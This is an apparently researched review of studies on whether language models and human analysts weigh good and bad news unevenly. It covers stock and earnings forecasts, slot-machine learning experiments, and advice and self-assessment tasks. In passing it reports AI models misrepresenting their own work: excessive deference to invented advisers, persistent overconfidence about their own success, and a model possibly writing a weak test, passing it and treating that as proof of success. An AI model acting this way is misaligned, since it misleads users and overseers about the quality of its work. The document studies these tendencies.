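The same analysts raised their share-price targets and forecasts for later quarters more often than they lowered them, by 11.2% to 9.3%. If bad news had been more common or had made a stronger impression, these numbers should have fallen more often too. In written reports, analysts who left their forecast unchanged predicted that a company would beat it about 30% more often than they predicted that it would miss. They had evidently noticed the good news but left it out of the forecast that the company would soon have to beat. The researchers' explanation is that managers like to beat forecasts, so a low quarterly forecast pleases them as much as a high price target does.

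These figures measure how often analysts revise their forecasts, not how much they revise them for a given amount of news, so they don't contradict Easterwood and Nutt outright. Analysts could raise their forecasts rarely but by too much. The figures do show that whether analysts respond more to good or bad news can depend on which number they are asked to produce. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) describes a similar split between the near term and the long term. The most optimistic long-term outlooks tended to follow bad news, and the paper attributes this to overreaction to bad news about the near term.

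Stevens and Williams (2004), in *Inefficiency in Earnings Forecasts*, studied people's forecasts in a laboratory, with no managers involved, to separate ordinary human judgment from the incentives specific to analysts. Participants underreacted to both positive and negative information, and generally underreacted more to the positive. Stevens and Williams concluded that human judgment is unlikely to cause analysts' overreaction to good news.

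That leaves incentives as a likely cause, but only by elimination. Analysts may also choose to follow companies they already think well of, and the accounting effects that Abarbanell and Lehavy describe would remain even if analysts had no incentive to please anyone. The experiment provides its strongest evidence against a universal human tendency to favour good news, and it fits poorly with the idea that language models would learn such a tendency from human writing in general.

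Chat models also learn from an audience, because preference training rewards answers that people like. The analysts' record suggests that such a reward would push each number towards what the audience wants it to be, rather than make every answer more optimistic. A sales manager whose bonus depends on beating a forecast may prefer a cautious one but also enjoy hearing that the business has a great future. Testing a model on only one kind of number could therefore miss the bias or get its direction wrong.

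Analysts and language models differ in ways that limit the comparison. An analyst deals with the same managers every quarter and knows what they want, whereas the people who rate a model's answers in training seldom have a stake in the company. The analysts also seem to have been more optimistic than their quarterly forecasts showed, but a model's low forecast is not evidence of a higher estimate that it did not report. An analyst's errors become clear within months, when the company reports its earnings. Raters usually judge a model's forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so errors that please people might persist more easily in a model.

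### Models whose forecasts are too high or too low

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) found that forecasts of share returns by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, were too high. The researchers gave the model up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's return. Across 10,000 cases, the past returns averaged 1.4% a month and the next month's return averaged 1.15%, but the model's forecasts averaged 2.2%. This average bias does not show how the model responds to a good or a bad month.

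However, when GPT-4o was asked for the return that a stock had only a one-in-ten chance of beating, its answers were well below what past returns implied. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy's summary of a January 2026 talk by Clifton Green, reports the same combination of a high average forecast and a low upper limit in an updated version of the work, which added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

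GPT-4o hardly ever forecast a negative return, perhaps only because of the textbook idea that investors don't hold shares they expect to lose money on. A floor at zero could easily mislead a researcher looking for an asymmetry. Suppose a model forecasts 2% for a stock that has averaged 2% a month, and 0% for a stock that has averaged −2%. The model would seem to update less on bad news, because its forecasts follow good histories but don't reflect how bad the bad ones are. A floor might also contribute to Chen and colleagues' finding that the forecasts depended most on a stock's best past months.

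Earnings forecasts do not show the same optimism. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 13 models read companies' quarterly reports and forecast the next quarter's earnings. On average, the forecasts were slightly pessimistic, at the 43rd percentile of human analysts' forecasts for the same company. When the researchers instead asked for an adjustment to the analysts' average, which the models had seen in both versions, the forecasts rose to the 54th percentile, which is slightly optimistic.

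Human analysts are also an unreliable benchmark. If they keep quarterly forecasts low to please managers, a model whose forecasts are slightly lower than theirs is not necessarily far too low, and one whose forecasts are slightly higher may be about right. The percentiles measure how high the forecasts are. The adjustments come closer to measuring updates, since each starts from a known number and is made after reading new evidence, but Wang and colleagues did not compare adjustments after good and bad quarters.

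A model can also be too optimistic because it was not trained on the bad news. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 4,978 companies listed in China. ChatGPT's price forecasts were higher than DeepSeek's by an average of 2.4 yuan, or about 12.5% of the average share price. Its forecasts of earnings per share were higher by 0.4 yuan, or about 68% of the average actual figure. They were also less accurate, so the extra optimism was not justified.

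Cao and colleagues traced the difference between ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's forecasts to news coverage. Relative to DeepSeek, ChatGPT was most optimistic about companies whose bad news had appeared in Chinese media but not in American media, and it was pessimistic when the missing news was good. When the researchers added summaries of two years of Chinese news to the prompt, the gap disappeared, mainly because ChatGPT's forecasts fell. There was also no gap for invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, which is evidence against the idea that post-training had made one model more favorable toward Chinese firms. A bias that post-training had given both models would cancel out in this comparison.

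The main result is a difference in level, although Cao and colleagues did separate good news from bad when they measured coverage. It also suggests a problem for experiments on updating, which they can avoid by using invented companies. Suppose a model learned a real company's good news in training but never saw its bad news. If a user then supplies both, the good news should change the forecast little, because the model has already counted it, while the bad news should lower it sharply. The model would seem to react much more strongly to bad news even though it had weighed everything correctly.

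### Models' responses to gains, losses and surprises

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues compares responses to good and bad news. They gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank the stocks by their likely return in the following week. People had already ranked the same stocks in an online contest called Forcerank. Both the people and the model favoured stocks that had risen recently, although such stocks in this contest tended to do slightly worse afterwards. When the researchers estimated separate weights for past gains and losses, they found that people gave more weight to losses and GPT-4o gave more weight to gains, though Markus' Academy describes the model's response to gains as only somewhat stronger.

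This is the closest result in finance to a good-news asymmetry in a language model. The ranking format also rules out a simple level bias, because the model cannot rank all ten stocks near the top. But the model ranked the stocks only once, after seeing the returns, so the weights measure how it used evidence in one answer, not how its answer changed. The experiment also lacked a neutral control, such as rainfall figures in place of returns.

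*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) measured true before-and-after updates with a regression similar to the one economists use on analysts. The researchers generated series of numbers in which each value equals a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random shock. The open model Qwen3-32B forecast each value twice, first two steps ahead and again after seeing one more number. The researchers then regressed the error in the later forecast on the size of the revision. The slope would be zero for a rational forecaster.

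The model's slope was negative at every setting. When the fraction was zero, so the latest number did not help predict the next one, the slope was −0.456. On average, for every 10 points the model raised its forecast, the outcome fell another 4.6 points short of it. When shocks were permanent, the added shortfall was 2.6 points. Telling the model to act as a sophisticated rational investor made little difference. Further training on about 30,000 examples with correct forecasts brought the slope to between −0.073 and −0.027, too small to distinguish from zero.

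The result shows overreaction, but random mistakes in the later forecast would also push the slope below zero, because any mistake that raises the revision lowers the error by the same amount. Gao and colleagues suggest that models learn to overreact from financial writing and that human feedback may strengthen the tendency, but they tested a finished chat model without comparing it to its base model. They also did not report upward and downward revisions separately. Reporting them separately would make the experiment a good test of uneven updating, because upward and downward shocks are equally likely and equally informative by design. The experimenter could label the numbers as profits in one run and costs in another, and use the unlabelled numbers as a neutral control.

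Real earnings announcements mix facts with tone. *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (Khaybullina, 2026) separates the two by using artificial announcements in which earnings either beat or missed investors' expectations. Each came with a cheerful or gloomy comment, which the prompt described as an opinion containing no new facts. Khaybullina measured the probability that six small chat models gave to a positive share price reaction.

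In the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, an earnings beat instead of a miss raised that probability by 86.8 percentage points, and a cheerful comment instead of a gloomy one raised it by 9.8. In Phi-3.5-mini, the comment raised it by 45.0 points and the earnings by only 6.6. The other four models hardly responded to the earnings. They may not have been able to tell a beat from a miss, because when Khaybullina asked whether earnings had beaten expectations, they answered correctly only 51% to 64% of the time, with 50% expected from guessing. Their weak response to earnings is therefore weak evidence about how a capable model would treat the same announcement.

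Khaybullina measured responses to evidence rather than levels, but each of her figures is the difference between the results for a good version and a bad version. A difference of 45 points could be a rise of 40 after a cheerful comment and a fall of 5 after a gloomy one, or a rise of 5 and a fall of 40. To compare responses to good and bad news, an experiment needs a neutral baseline, such as earnings that exactly match expectations or an announcement with no comment.

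Trading decisions provide less direct evidence. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested trading agents, which are language models that decide whether to buy or sell a share. The tests covered 409 occasions when a large US company's shares fell by at least 3% on bad news. Some of the agents first stated how large a fall the news justified. An agent based on Google's Gemini judged nearly every fall an overreaction and bought in 96% of cases. The agents also mostly bought before earnings announcements, when nobody knew whether the news would be good or bad.

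This does not show that the agents refuse to accept bad news. Buying after a fall was not obviously foolish, since shares regained at least half of the day's fall within 20 trading days in 47% of cases and fell by a further 10% at some point in 31%. The agents also bought readily before announcements, which suggests a general habit of buying, closer to a level bias than to an asymmetry. Wang did not include a matched set of rises after good news, which would have helped show whether the agents were sceptical of all large price movements or only of falls.

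Wang also found evidence that a model can remember outcomes, which is a problem for any test that uses real companies and past events. Given only a company's stock symbol and the dates, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted the direction of the share price's response to 59.2% of earnings announcements from before the end of its training data, but only 53.3% of later ones. A model that remembers the outcome may ignore misleading bad news for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues and Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by showing the models only numbers, without names or dates.

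### Analysts' ratings and investors' hopes

A model that reads analysts' reports can pick up their optimism without any preference of its own. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) collected 8,868 reports, of which 72% rated the company bullish and 26, or 0.3%, rated it bearish. By the paper's measure of later returns, 30% of the companies should have been rated bullish and 30% bearish. Hu and Zhao asked 19 models for their own ratings after reading the reports with and without the sentence stating the analyst's rating. Including that sentence raised GPT-5's agreement with the analysts from 87.4% to 94.6%, and most other models also moved closer to the analysts.

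The researchers then replaced the analyst's rating with a false one. GPT-5 gave the false rating in 33.5% of cases, and the other models did so in 11% to 60%. Every bullish report received a neutral or bearish rating, and most of the false ratings were less favorable than the originals. Models still adopted many of these, so it is unlikely that they follow analysts only when the analysts are optimistic. Some of the agreement with the false ratings would have happened anyway, since GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst's original rating in 12.6% of reports when it saw no rating.

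The experiment measures how far a stated opinion shifts a model's choice among three ratings, so it comes closer to measuring an update than a level. But Hu and Zhao did not report false upgrades and false downgrades separately. Separating them could answer the question if the analysis also accounted for how well each false rating fitted the rest of the report, because a downgrade is harder to believe in a report full of praise than in a lukewarm one.

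In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) tested whether models would soften their warnings about a fraudulent investment if the investor was already convinced it was good. He expected that training on human feedback would make them do so, but the investor's enthusiasm, if anything, slightly increased the warnings. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that models trained to please will tell investors what they want to hear.

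Powdthavee tested whether a model delivers bad news to someone who doesn't want it, but did not measure level bias or the size of updates, or compare unwelcome warnings with equally well-founded encouragement. Caution about fraud is also easy to justify, whatever the customer wants, so an investor excited about an honest but overpriced company would be a harder test.

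## Language models learning from wins and losses in slot-machine games

The experimenter sets the odds in a slot-machine game, so working out what a player should learn from good and bad results is easier than in the stock market. In 2024, researchers reported that language models playing such games learned far more from wins than from losses. The models only chose machines and never stated a belief, so this apparent good-news asymmetry depends on how the researchers inferred beliefs from choices.

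### The game and the learning rule

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Anthropic's Claude 1.3 visit four imaginary casinos 24 times each. Every casino had two machines, and each play paid either 50 cents or nothing. In one casino both machines paid out 25% of the time, in another both paid out 75% of the time, and in the other two, one machine paid out 25% of the time and the other 75%. The researchers did not give Claude these chances. Before each visit, Claude received a list of its earlier plays and their payouts, then chose a machine. The researchers did not retrain the model between visits, so anything it learned came from the list. They ran the whole game 50 times.

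To estimate what Claude expected from each machine, they used the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a classic model of human learning:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payout − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the machine paid and what the player expected. A learning rate of 0 means that the player ignores the result, and a rate of 1 means that the latest payout replaces the old estimate. The researchers let the rate differ between better-than-expected and worse-than-expected results. A second formula makes the player more likely to pick the machine with the higher estimate. The researchers then looked for the rates that best explained Claude's choices.

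The best-fitting learning rates averaged 0.87 after better-than-expected results and 0.10 after worse ones. Suppose the player expects 25 cents from a machine, halfway between the two possible payouts. A win is 25 cents better than expected, so the estimate rises by 0.87 × 25 cents, to about 47 cents. A loss is 25 cents worse than expected, but the estimate falls by only 0.10 × 25 cents, to 22.5 cents.

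A learning rate measures each change in an estimate as a share of its headroom, the most the estimate could have moved in that direction. This scale makes even a Bayesian appear to update unevenly on good and bad news about a single yes-or-no claim, but it suits the task of learning how often a slot machine pays out. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, shows that a Bayesian who starts with no idea of the chances moves by the same share after a win as after a loss. That share is a third of the headroom after the first result, a quarter after the second, and so on.

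A player who learned at rates of 0.87 from wins and 0.10 from losses would become far too optimistic. Over many plays, the player's average estimate would imply odds of winning 8.7 times the true odds, which is the ratio of the two rates. A machine that paid out 25% of the time would seem to pay out about 74% of the time, and one that paid out 75% of the time would seem to pay out 96% of the time. The error would level off because older results gradually lose their influence on the estimate. Schubert and colleagues did not ask Claude how often it thought each machine paid out, so we don't know whether it would have given answers like these.

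### Good news, or proof of a good choice?

The experiment copied one on people. Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, had 50 people play for 50 euro cents or nothing, and another 35 play a version in which they won or lost 50 cents. In both groups, the average learning rate was higher after better-than-expected results, but the gap was much smaller than Claude's:

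| Player | Rate after better-than-expected results | Rate after worse-than-expected results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1.3 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| 50 people, win or nothing | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 35 people, win or lose | 0.45 | 0.18 |

For 25 of the first 50 people, a single learning rate explained the choices better than two, a split that the averages don't show. Palminteri and Lebreton (2022) report in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* that the same asymmetry generally appears across different situations and species.

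In the game Lefebvre and colleagues used, a win always confirmed the player's choice, so they could not tell whether people were responding to good results in general or to results that confirmed their choices. Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues separated the two in four experiments with about a hundred people, who chose freely on some turns and had to follow the experimenters' choice on others. According to *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris, participants gave more weight to good results than to bad ones after free choices, but weighted them equally after imposed choices.

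Schubert and colleagues ran similar tests on Claude. In one, the list sometimes also showed what the other machine would have paid. Claude's choices again suggested a higher learning rate after good results from the machine it had played, but a higher rate after bad results from the machine it had not played. The data fitted best with one rate for results that supported Claude's choice (a win on its own machine or a loss on the other) and a lower rate for results that counted against it.

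In another test, some entries in the list said that "someone else" had played. For Claude's own plays, the learning rates were 0.35 after good results and 0.08 after bad ones. For the other player's results, a single rate for good and bad results gave the best fit.

The reversal for the unplayed machine is the strongest evidence that confirmation matters more than good news. A player who simply liked good news would give extra weight to a win on either machine, since either could pay out on a later visit. The result for the other player's turns is weaker evidence, because those payouts did not count towards Claude's total and so were less valuable to it. The statistical comparison also penalises each extra learning rate, so it might have missed a small asymmetry.

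So if Claude did learn unevenly, it favored results that confirmed its own choices, rather than good news in general. When a user asks a model to revise a forecast about a new venture, the model did not choose the venture. Its task is more like reading about someone else's turn, where good and bad results seemed to count equally.

### Networks trained only to earn rewards

Schubert and colleagues also trained small neural networks to play the same games. In each round of training, they drew new chances of winning for the machines, let a network play, and adjusted it to earn more. After training, they froze the networks, let them play, and fitted the same learning rule to their choices. The networks earned more than either Claude or people and showed the same three patterns. Their learning rate was higher for good results than for bad ones from the chosen machine, higher for bad results than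 for good ones from the unchosen machine, and the same for both when they had no control over the choice.

These networks never read any text and nobody rated their answers, so preference training is not needed to produce the pattern. The expanded version that Schubert and colleagues presented at a conference later in 2024 also supports this. It found nearly the same result with Claude 1.2 and added seven other models. Four of these were base and chat versions of Meta's open model Llama-2, in two sizes. Even the base models had higher learning rates after good results.

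Chat training seemed to widen the gap between the two rates, by about 0.21 in the Llama-2 models. The gap was about 0.27 smaller in the models with 70 billion parameters than in those with 7 billion. Chat training may have amplified a tendency that the base models already had, but the comparison of chat and base models rests on only two pairs from one family. It also can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the other training that turns a base model into a chat model.

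Networks rewarded only for winning may learn unevenly because doing so can help them win. Earlier simulations that Schubert and colleagues cite found that optimism helps when payouts are rare because it makes poor machines easier to tell apart. For example, if a player has learning rates of 0.4 for wins and 0.1 for losses, its estimated odds settle at four times the true odds. If two machines pay out 10% and 40% of the time, the player's estimates average 31% and 73%, a gap of 42 points instead of 30. If the machines pay out 60% and 90% of the time, the estimates average 86% and 97%, a gap of less than 12 points. A pessimist would find it easier to pick the better machine in that second case.

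This can't fully explain the networks' behaviour, because they trained on good machines as often as on poor ones. Chambon and colleagues offer a broader explanation. In their simulations, as ENS describes them, players biased towards confirming their own choices earned the most, and their results varied less. A player who has found the better machine loses money by abandoning it after a short run of bad luck, and discounting losses prevents this.

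The networks may not have learned unevenly. When Godara simulated unbiased Bayesian players and fitted the usual learning rule to their choices, the fit still showed both biases. The rule assumes constant learning rates, whereas a Bayesian's rate shrinks as evidence builds up. After 20 plays of a machine, one more loss moves a Bayesian's estimate by only 1/23 of the distance to zero, so the player rarely switches. A rule with constant rates can reproduce this behavior only by giving losses too little weight. Schubert and colleagues say that this kind of training produces approximately Bayesian players, so the biases found in their networks could also be an artifact of the fitted rule.

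### A habit of repeating choices

A habit of repeating choices can also make a player seem to learn less from losses than from wins. Suppose a player loses on machine B and then plays B again. The loss may have barely changed the player's estimate of B, or the player may tend to repeat choices. If the fitted rule has no term for habit, the repetition lowers the estimated learning rate for losses.

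Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated players who learned equally from good and bad results but tended to repeat their choices. The usual analysis wrongly indicated that these players learned more from good results. When the players could also see what the other machine would have paid, it wrongly indicated that they learned more from results that supported their choices. Adding a term for habit to the analysis removed these false asymmetries, and the analysis still showed an asymmetry for simulated players who really did learn unevenly.

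Sugawara and Katahira then tested people online, with 143 in each version of the game. The usual analysis found the familiar asymmetry, but it disappeared once they allowed for a habit that built up over several choices and gradually faded. Allowing only for the most recent choice did not eliminate the asymmetry, which may be why an earlier study that considered repetition still found one.

They also reanalysed data from two older experiments. In the first, habit explained the asymmetry when people saw only their own results, but some bias towards confirmation remained when they saw the results of both machines. In the second, people had learned more from *worse*-than-expected results, and allowing for habit made no difference. Habit therefore doesn't explain every result, but it is common enough that researchers need to account for it.

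Schubert and colleagues did not include a habit term, although they acknowledge that some other process could explain their results. If Claude tended to repeat its own choices, that could account for everything they found in it. This tendency would make Claude seem to discount losses on the machine it had played and wins on the one it had not, but it would not affect how Claude seemed to learn from someone else's turns.

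### Results from other models

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models on seven psychology experiments, including the four-casino game, which each model played ten times. The paper defines optimism bias as the learning rate after better-than-expected results minus the rate after worse-than-expected ones. Of the seven well-known models it discusses in detail, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all but Google's text-bison had a very strong optimism bias.

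This test is broader but not independent, because two of the researchers also worked on the Schubert paper and the fitted rule again lacked a habit term. CogBench compared models with and without human-feedback training on several other behaviours, but not specifically on this one.

Another CogBench experiment asked models to state their beliefs. The models were told how likely each of two urns was to have been picked and the colour of a ball drawn from the chosen urn, then gave the probability that the ball came from a particular urn. All seven models gave much more weight to the starting probability than to the ball's colour. Neither urn was better than the other, so the result shows a weak response to evidence in general, but not whether the models would respond more to good news than to bad.

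All these models are several generations old, and it is unclear whether newer ones would show the same gap between learning rates. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which are more recent but still not the latest. In each run, a model chose 100 times between two planets where it might find gold, and the researchers did 200 runs for each setting.

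When both planets had gold 25% of the time, neither was the better choice. Yet in 90% to 97% of runs at the least random setting, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 only 9%. People in a comparable experiment divided their choices almost evenly on average.

Wang and colleagues fitted a single learning rate for good and bad results, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the asymmetry. But a language model that repeats its choice after 97% of its losses could seem to ignore bad news in an analysis without a habit term. Wang and colleagues suggest adding such a term in future work.

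Other experiments suggest that the pattern depends on the task. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that models making 100 choices in a row relied on recent results much more than people did, sometimes to an extreme degree. Such a model should quickly leave a machine after a loss, unlike the models Wang and colleagues tested.

It is also not obvious what counts as a good result for a model. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, found that models' choices reflected how a payout compared with the alternatives available at the time, as well as its size. They found preliminary signs of this in a base model too. The usual learning rule assigns 50 cents the same value whatever the other machine pays, so researchers who use it may misidentify which results count as better than expected for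 a model.

A simpler experiment could avoid most of these problems by asking the model to state a belief. The experimenter would show the model a list of 20 plays on one machine, ten wins and ten losses in random order, and ask how likely the next play is to win. The model would make no choices, so a habit of repeating them could not affect its answer. If Claude's fitted learning rates described its beliefs, its answers would average about 90%, whereas those of a model that weighed wins and losses evenly would average about 50%. Repeating the test with "you played" changed to "someone else played" would show whether the model gives more weight to results that confirm its own choices.

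## Advice, success and failure, and a model's own past verdicts

The slot-machine games suggested that language models give extra weight to results that confirm their choices, but an experiment with advice found the opposite. Evidence against a model's answer lowered its confidence far too much, while evidence for the answer raised it by roughly the right amount. In that experiment and two others, the news is about the model itself, namely whether its answer is right, whether it will succeed at a task, or how strict its earlier verdicts were.

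### Advice for and against an answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, put 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities to Google's Gemma 3 12B. A second message then told Gemma that another language model had chosen either the same answer or the other one, and gave that adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. In a third version, the message left out the adviser's choice. The researchers invented the adviser and set its answers and accuracy themselves.

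They compared Gemma with an ideal observer, an imaginary reasoner that starts from the model's own first confidence and applies Bayes' rule to the advice. Suppose the model is 80% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time. Support from the adviser has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which takes the ideal observer to 90.3%. Opposition has a ratio of 3/7, which takes it to 63.2%. Even the ideal observer therefore moves further on opposing advice in percentage points, by 16.8 points against 10.3. To allow for this, the researchers divided each change in the model's confidence by the ideal observer's change:

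| Model | Opposing advice | Supporting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.095 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 |

In the example, the figures in the first row would lower the model's confidence to about 37% or raise it to about 91%. At 37%, the model would drop an answer that the ideal observer would keep.

Part of this gap comes from the probability scale. A model at 80% can rise by at most 20 points, which is less than twice the ideal rise, but it can fall by up to 80. If a model overweighted both kinds of advice equally in log-odds and fell to 37% after opposition, it would rise to 96.5% after support, giving ratios of 2.58 for opposition and 1.60 for support. Gemma's 1.095 is well below 1.60, so the ceiling probably explains only part of the gap. The ratios are also unstable when advice is weak, because the ideal change is then close to zero.

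The model's changes of mind don't depend on these ratios, and it also switches too readily. An ideal observer abandons its answer only if its confidence in that answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When an adviser with 60% accuracy disagreed, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 92%. With 70% accuracy, the threshold was 96%. Even when the adviser's accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin flip, Gemma usually switched if its initial confidence was below 77%.

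This is the reverse of a confirmation bias. It isn't a good-news or bad-news asymmetry in the plain sense, because nobody gains or loses from a city's latitude. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that preference training may make models too deferential, but they did not test a model without it.

### When the model can see its first answer

All the results so far come from conversations in which the researchers replaced the model's first answer with "xx". A person would still remember the answer, but these models had no record of it outside the conversation. "Opposing" advice therefore contradicted the model's own earlier answer, which was no longer in its context.

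When the researchers left the answer visible, it had the opposite effect. Showing Gemma the answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, with no new evidence. Opposing advice led Gemma to change its answer 85.0% of the time when the answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. The next table gives the average gap between each model's final confidence and the ideal observer's, in percentage points. A minus sign means the model was less confident than it should have been.

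| Model | First answer | No advice | Supporting advice | Opposing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Hidden | 0.1 | 5.1 | −30.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Visible | 21.0 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Hidden | −7.9 | 2.7 | −33.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Visible | 14.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | Hidden | −15.4 | −1.5 | −31.2 |
| GPT-4o | Visible | 13.6 | 4.7 | −25.0 |

When Gemma 3 27B could see its own answer, its confidence after opposing advice was almost exactly right, apparently because two errors cancelled out. It gave too much weight to both its own answer and the advice. A researcher who tested only ordinary conversations, where the answer stays visible, might have concluded that the model weighed opposing advice correctly.

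GPT-4o's results with a hidden answer are harder to interpret. Its confidence in its first choice fell by 15.4 points even without advice, and it changed its answer in 35.2% of those cases. About half of its shortfall after opposing advice may therefore be unrelated to the advice. Subtracting this drift from both of the other figures leaves GPT-4o 15.8 points too low after opposing advice and 13.9 points too high after supporting advice, which is nearly symmetrical. The subtraction is rough, because confidence can't move freely near 0% or 100%. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma had no such drift, so its results are much easier to interpret.

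A visible answer might raise a model's confidence because the model simply copies it. To check, the researchers used a trivial task, picking the even number from a pair, and sometimes presented a wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed these false answers 74.5% of the time but its real ones only 8.8% of the time, so it was still taking the question into account.

Whether the answer is the model's own seems to matter more. When the message attributed the visible answer to a different model of similar size, Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six open models, which gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's made its confidence more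 accurate.

Most of the other experiments used the beliefs a model stated, but Kumaran and colleagues read the probabilities that the model assigned to "a" and "b" as its next word, and rescaled them to match how often its answers were right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that word probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, while a reported percentage more closely reflects how ready the model is to commit to one. A model might therefore overreact to opposition on one measure but not on the other.

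### Predicting success after wins and losses

A model's record on earlier tasks is broader evidence than advice about a city, because it bears on the model's ability and not just on one answer. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they could solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident. This is a level bias, since the models had not yet received any news about their performance.

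In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. For each one, the model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. A correct program earned a dollar and an incorrect one cost a dollar. The model saw the outcome of each contract it accepted, and the whole history stayed in the conversation. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, and ran 512 sequences.

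After eight contracts, every model still predicted on average that it would succeed more than half the time. The amount of learning differed between models:

- GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or the share of contracts it accepted, and its profits stayed near zero.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its predictions somewhat and, by the fifth contract, accepted only about half of the offers, which is the right share.
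- The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They got only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve.
- Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, although it was a larger model than they were.

Persistent overconfidence doesn't show that these models give too little weight to failure. Barkan and colleagues did not compare the change in confidence after a success with the change after a failure for any model, and a model that weighs every result correctly can still be overconfident if it starts with a strong and mistaken belief. Suppose a model starts with as much confidence as a record of eight successes and two failures would justify, which is 80%. After four more successes and four more failures, its record would be twelve out of eighteen, so it would still be overconfident at the ninth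 contract, with 67% confidence.

In the same example, a fair learner starting at 80% would raise its estimate by 1.8 points after one more success, to nine out of eleven, and lower it by 7.3 points after one more failure. When a model's estimate of success is high, a failure should move it more than a success does, because failure was less likely. A model that moved its estimate equally after each would be giving failures far too little weight.

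GPT-4.1's flat average is therefore ambiguous. Its predictions could have stayed the same after both successes and failures, or they could have fallen after failures and risen just as far after successes, which would be a strong good-news asymmetry. Sorting the predictions by the outcome of the previous contract would show which happened, as long as the comparison allowed for the difficulty of each new task and for declined contracts, which give a model no information about its own ability.

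The instructions bias the experiment towards caution. The models were told to take particular care to note earlier failures, described as a sign of overconfidence, but were given no matching advice about successes. Some of the learning may therefore be the models following instructions. The instructions also make GPT-4.1's lack of movement more striking, since it was shown the failures and warned to heed them.

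Acceptance rates can also make a small change in a model's predictions after failure look large. Many models turned down far more contracts although their predictions fell only slightly. Barkan and colleagues found that the models were risk-averse and fairly consistent, accepting a contract only if its predicted chance of success was above some threshold. If a model's threshold is 70%, it will accept a contract when its prediction is 72% and decline when its prediction drops to 68%.

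### Growing confidence during long tasks

The third experiment tested ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, on 499 realistic software repairs. A model could run up to 70 commands per repair. After every command, it estimated the chance that it would eventually fix the problem.

All the models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others. The Sonnet models grew confident quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which is reasonable, but their confidence also rose, though more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail.

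Correct updating can't produce that average rise. A model might expect to succeed 80% of the time but actually succeed only 60% of the time. Partway through, it looks for an encouraging sign that appears in 70% of successful attempts and 30% of failed ones. A Bayesian would raise the estimate to 90.3% on seeing the sign and lower it to 63.2% on not seeing it. The sign appears in 54% of attempts, so the estimates would average 77.8%, slightly below the original 80%. An overconfident reasoner who interprets any such sign correctly should lower its estimate on average.

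The Sonnet models became more confident of success, so they must have misread some of what they saw. This is the closest Barkan and colleagues' results come to a good-news asymmetry, and success is plainly the desirable outcome here. But a model could become more confident without treating good and bad signs differently. It might count each completed step as progress, whatever the step revealed, or it might write a weak test, pass it, and take that as proof of success. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to label individual steps as encouraging or discouraging and estimate how strongly each one predicts success.

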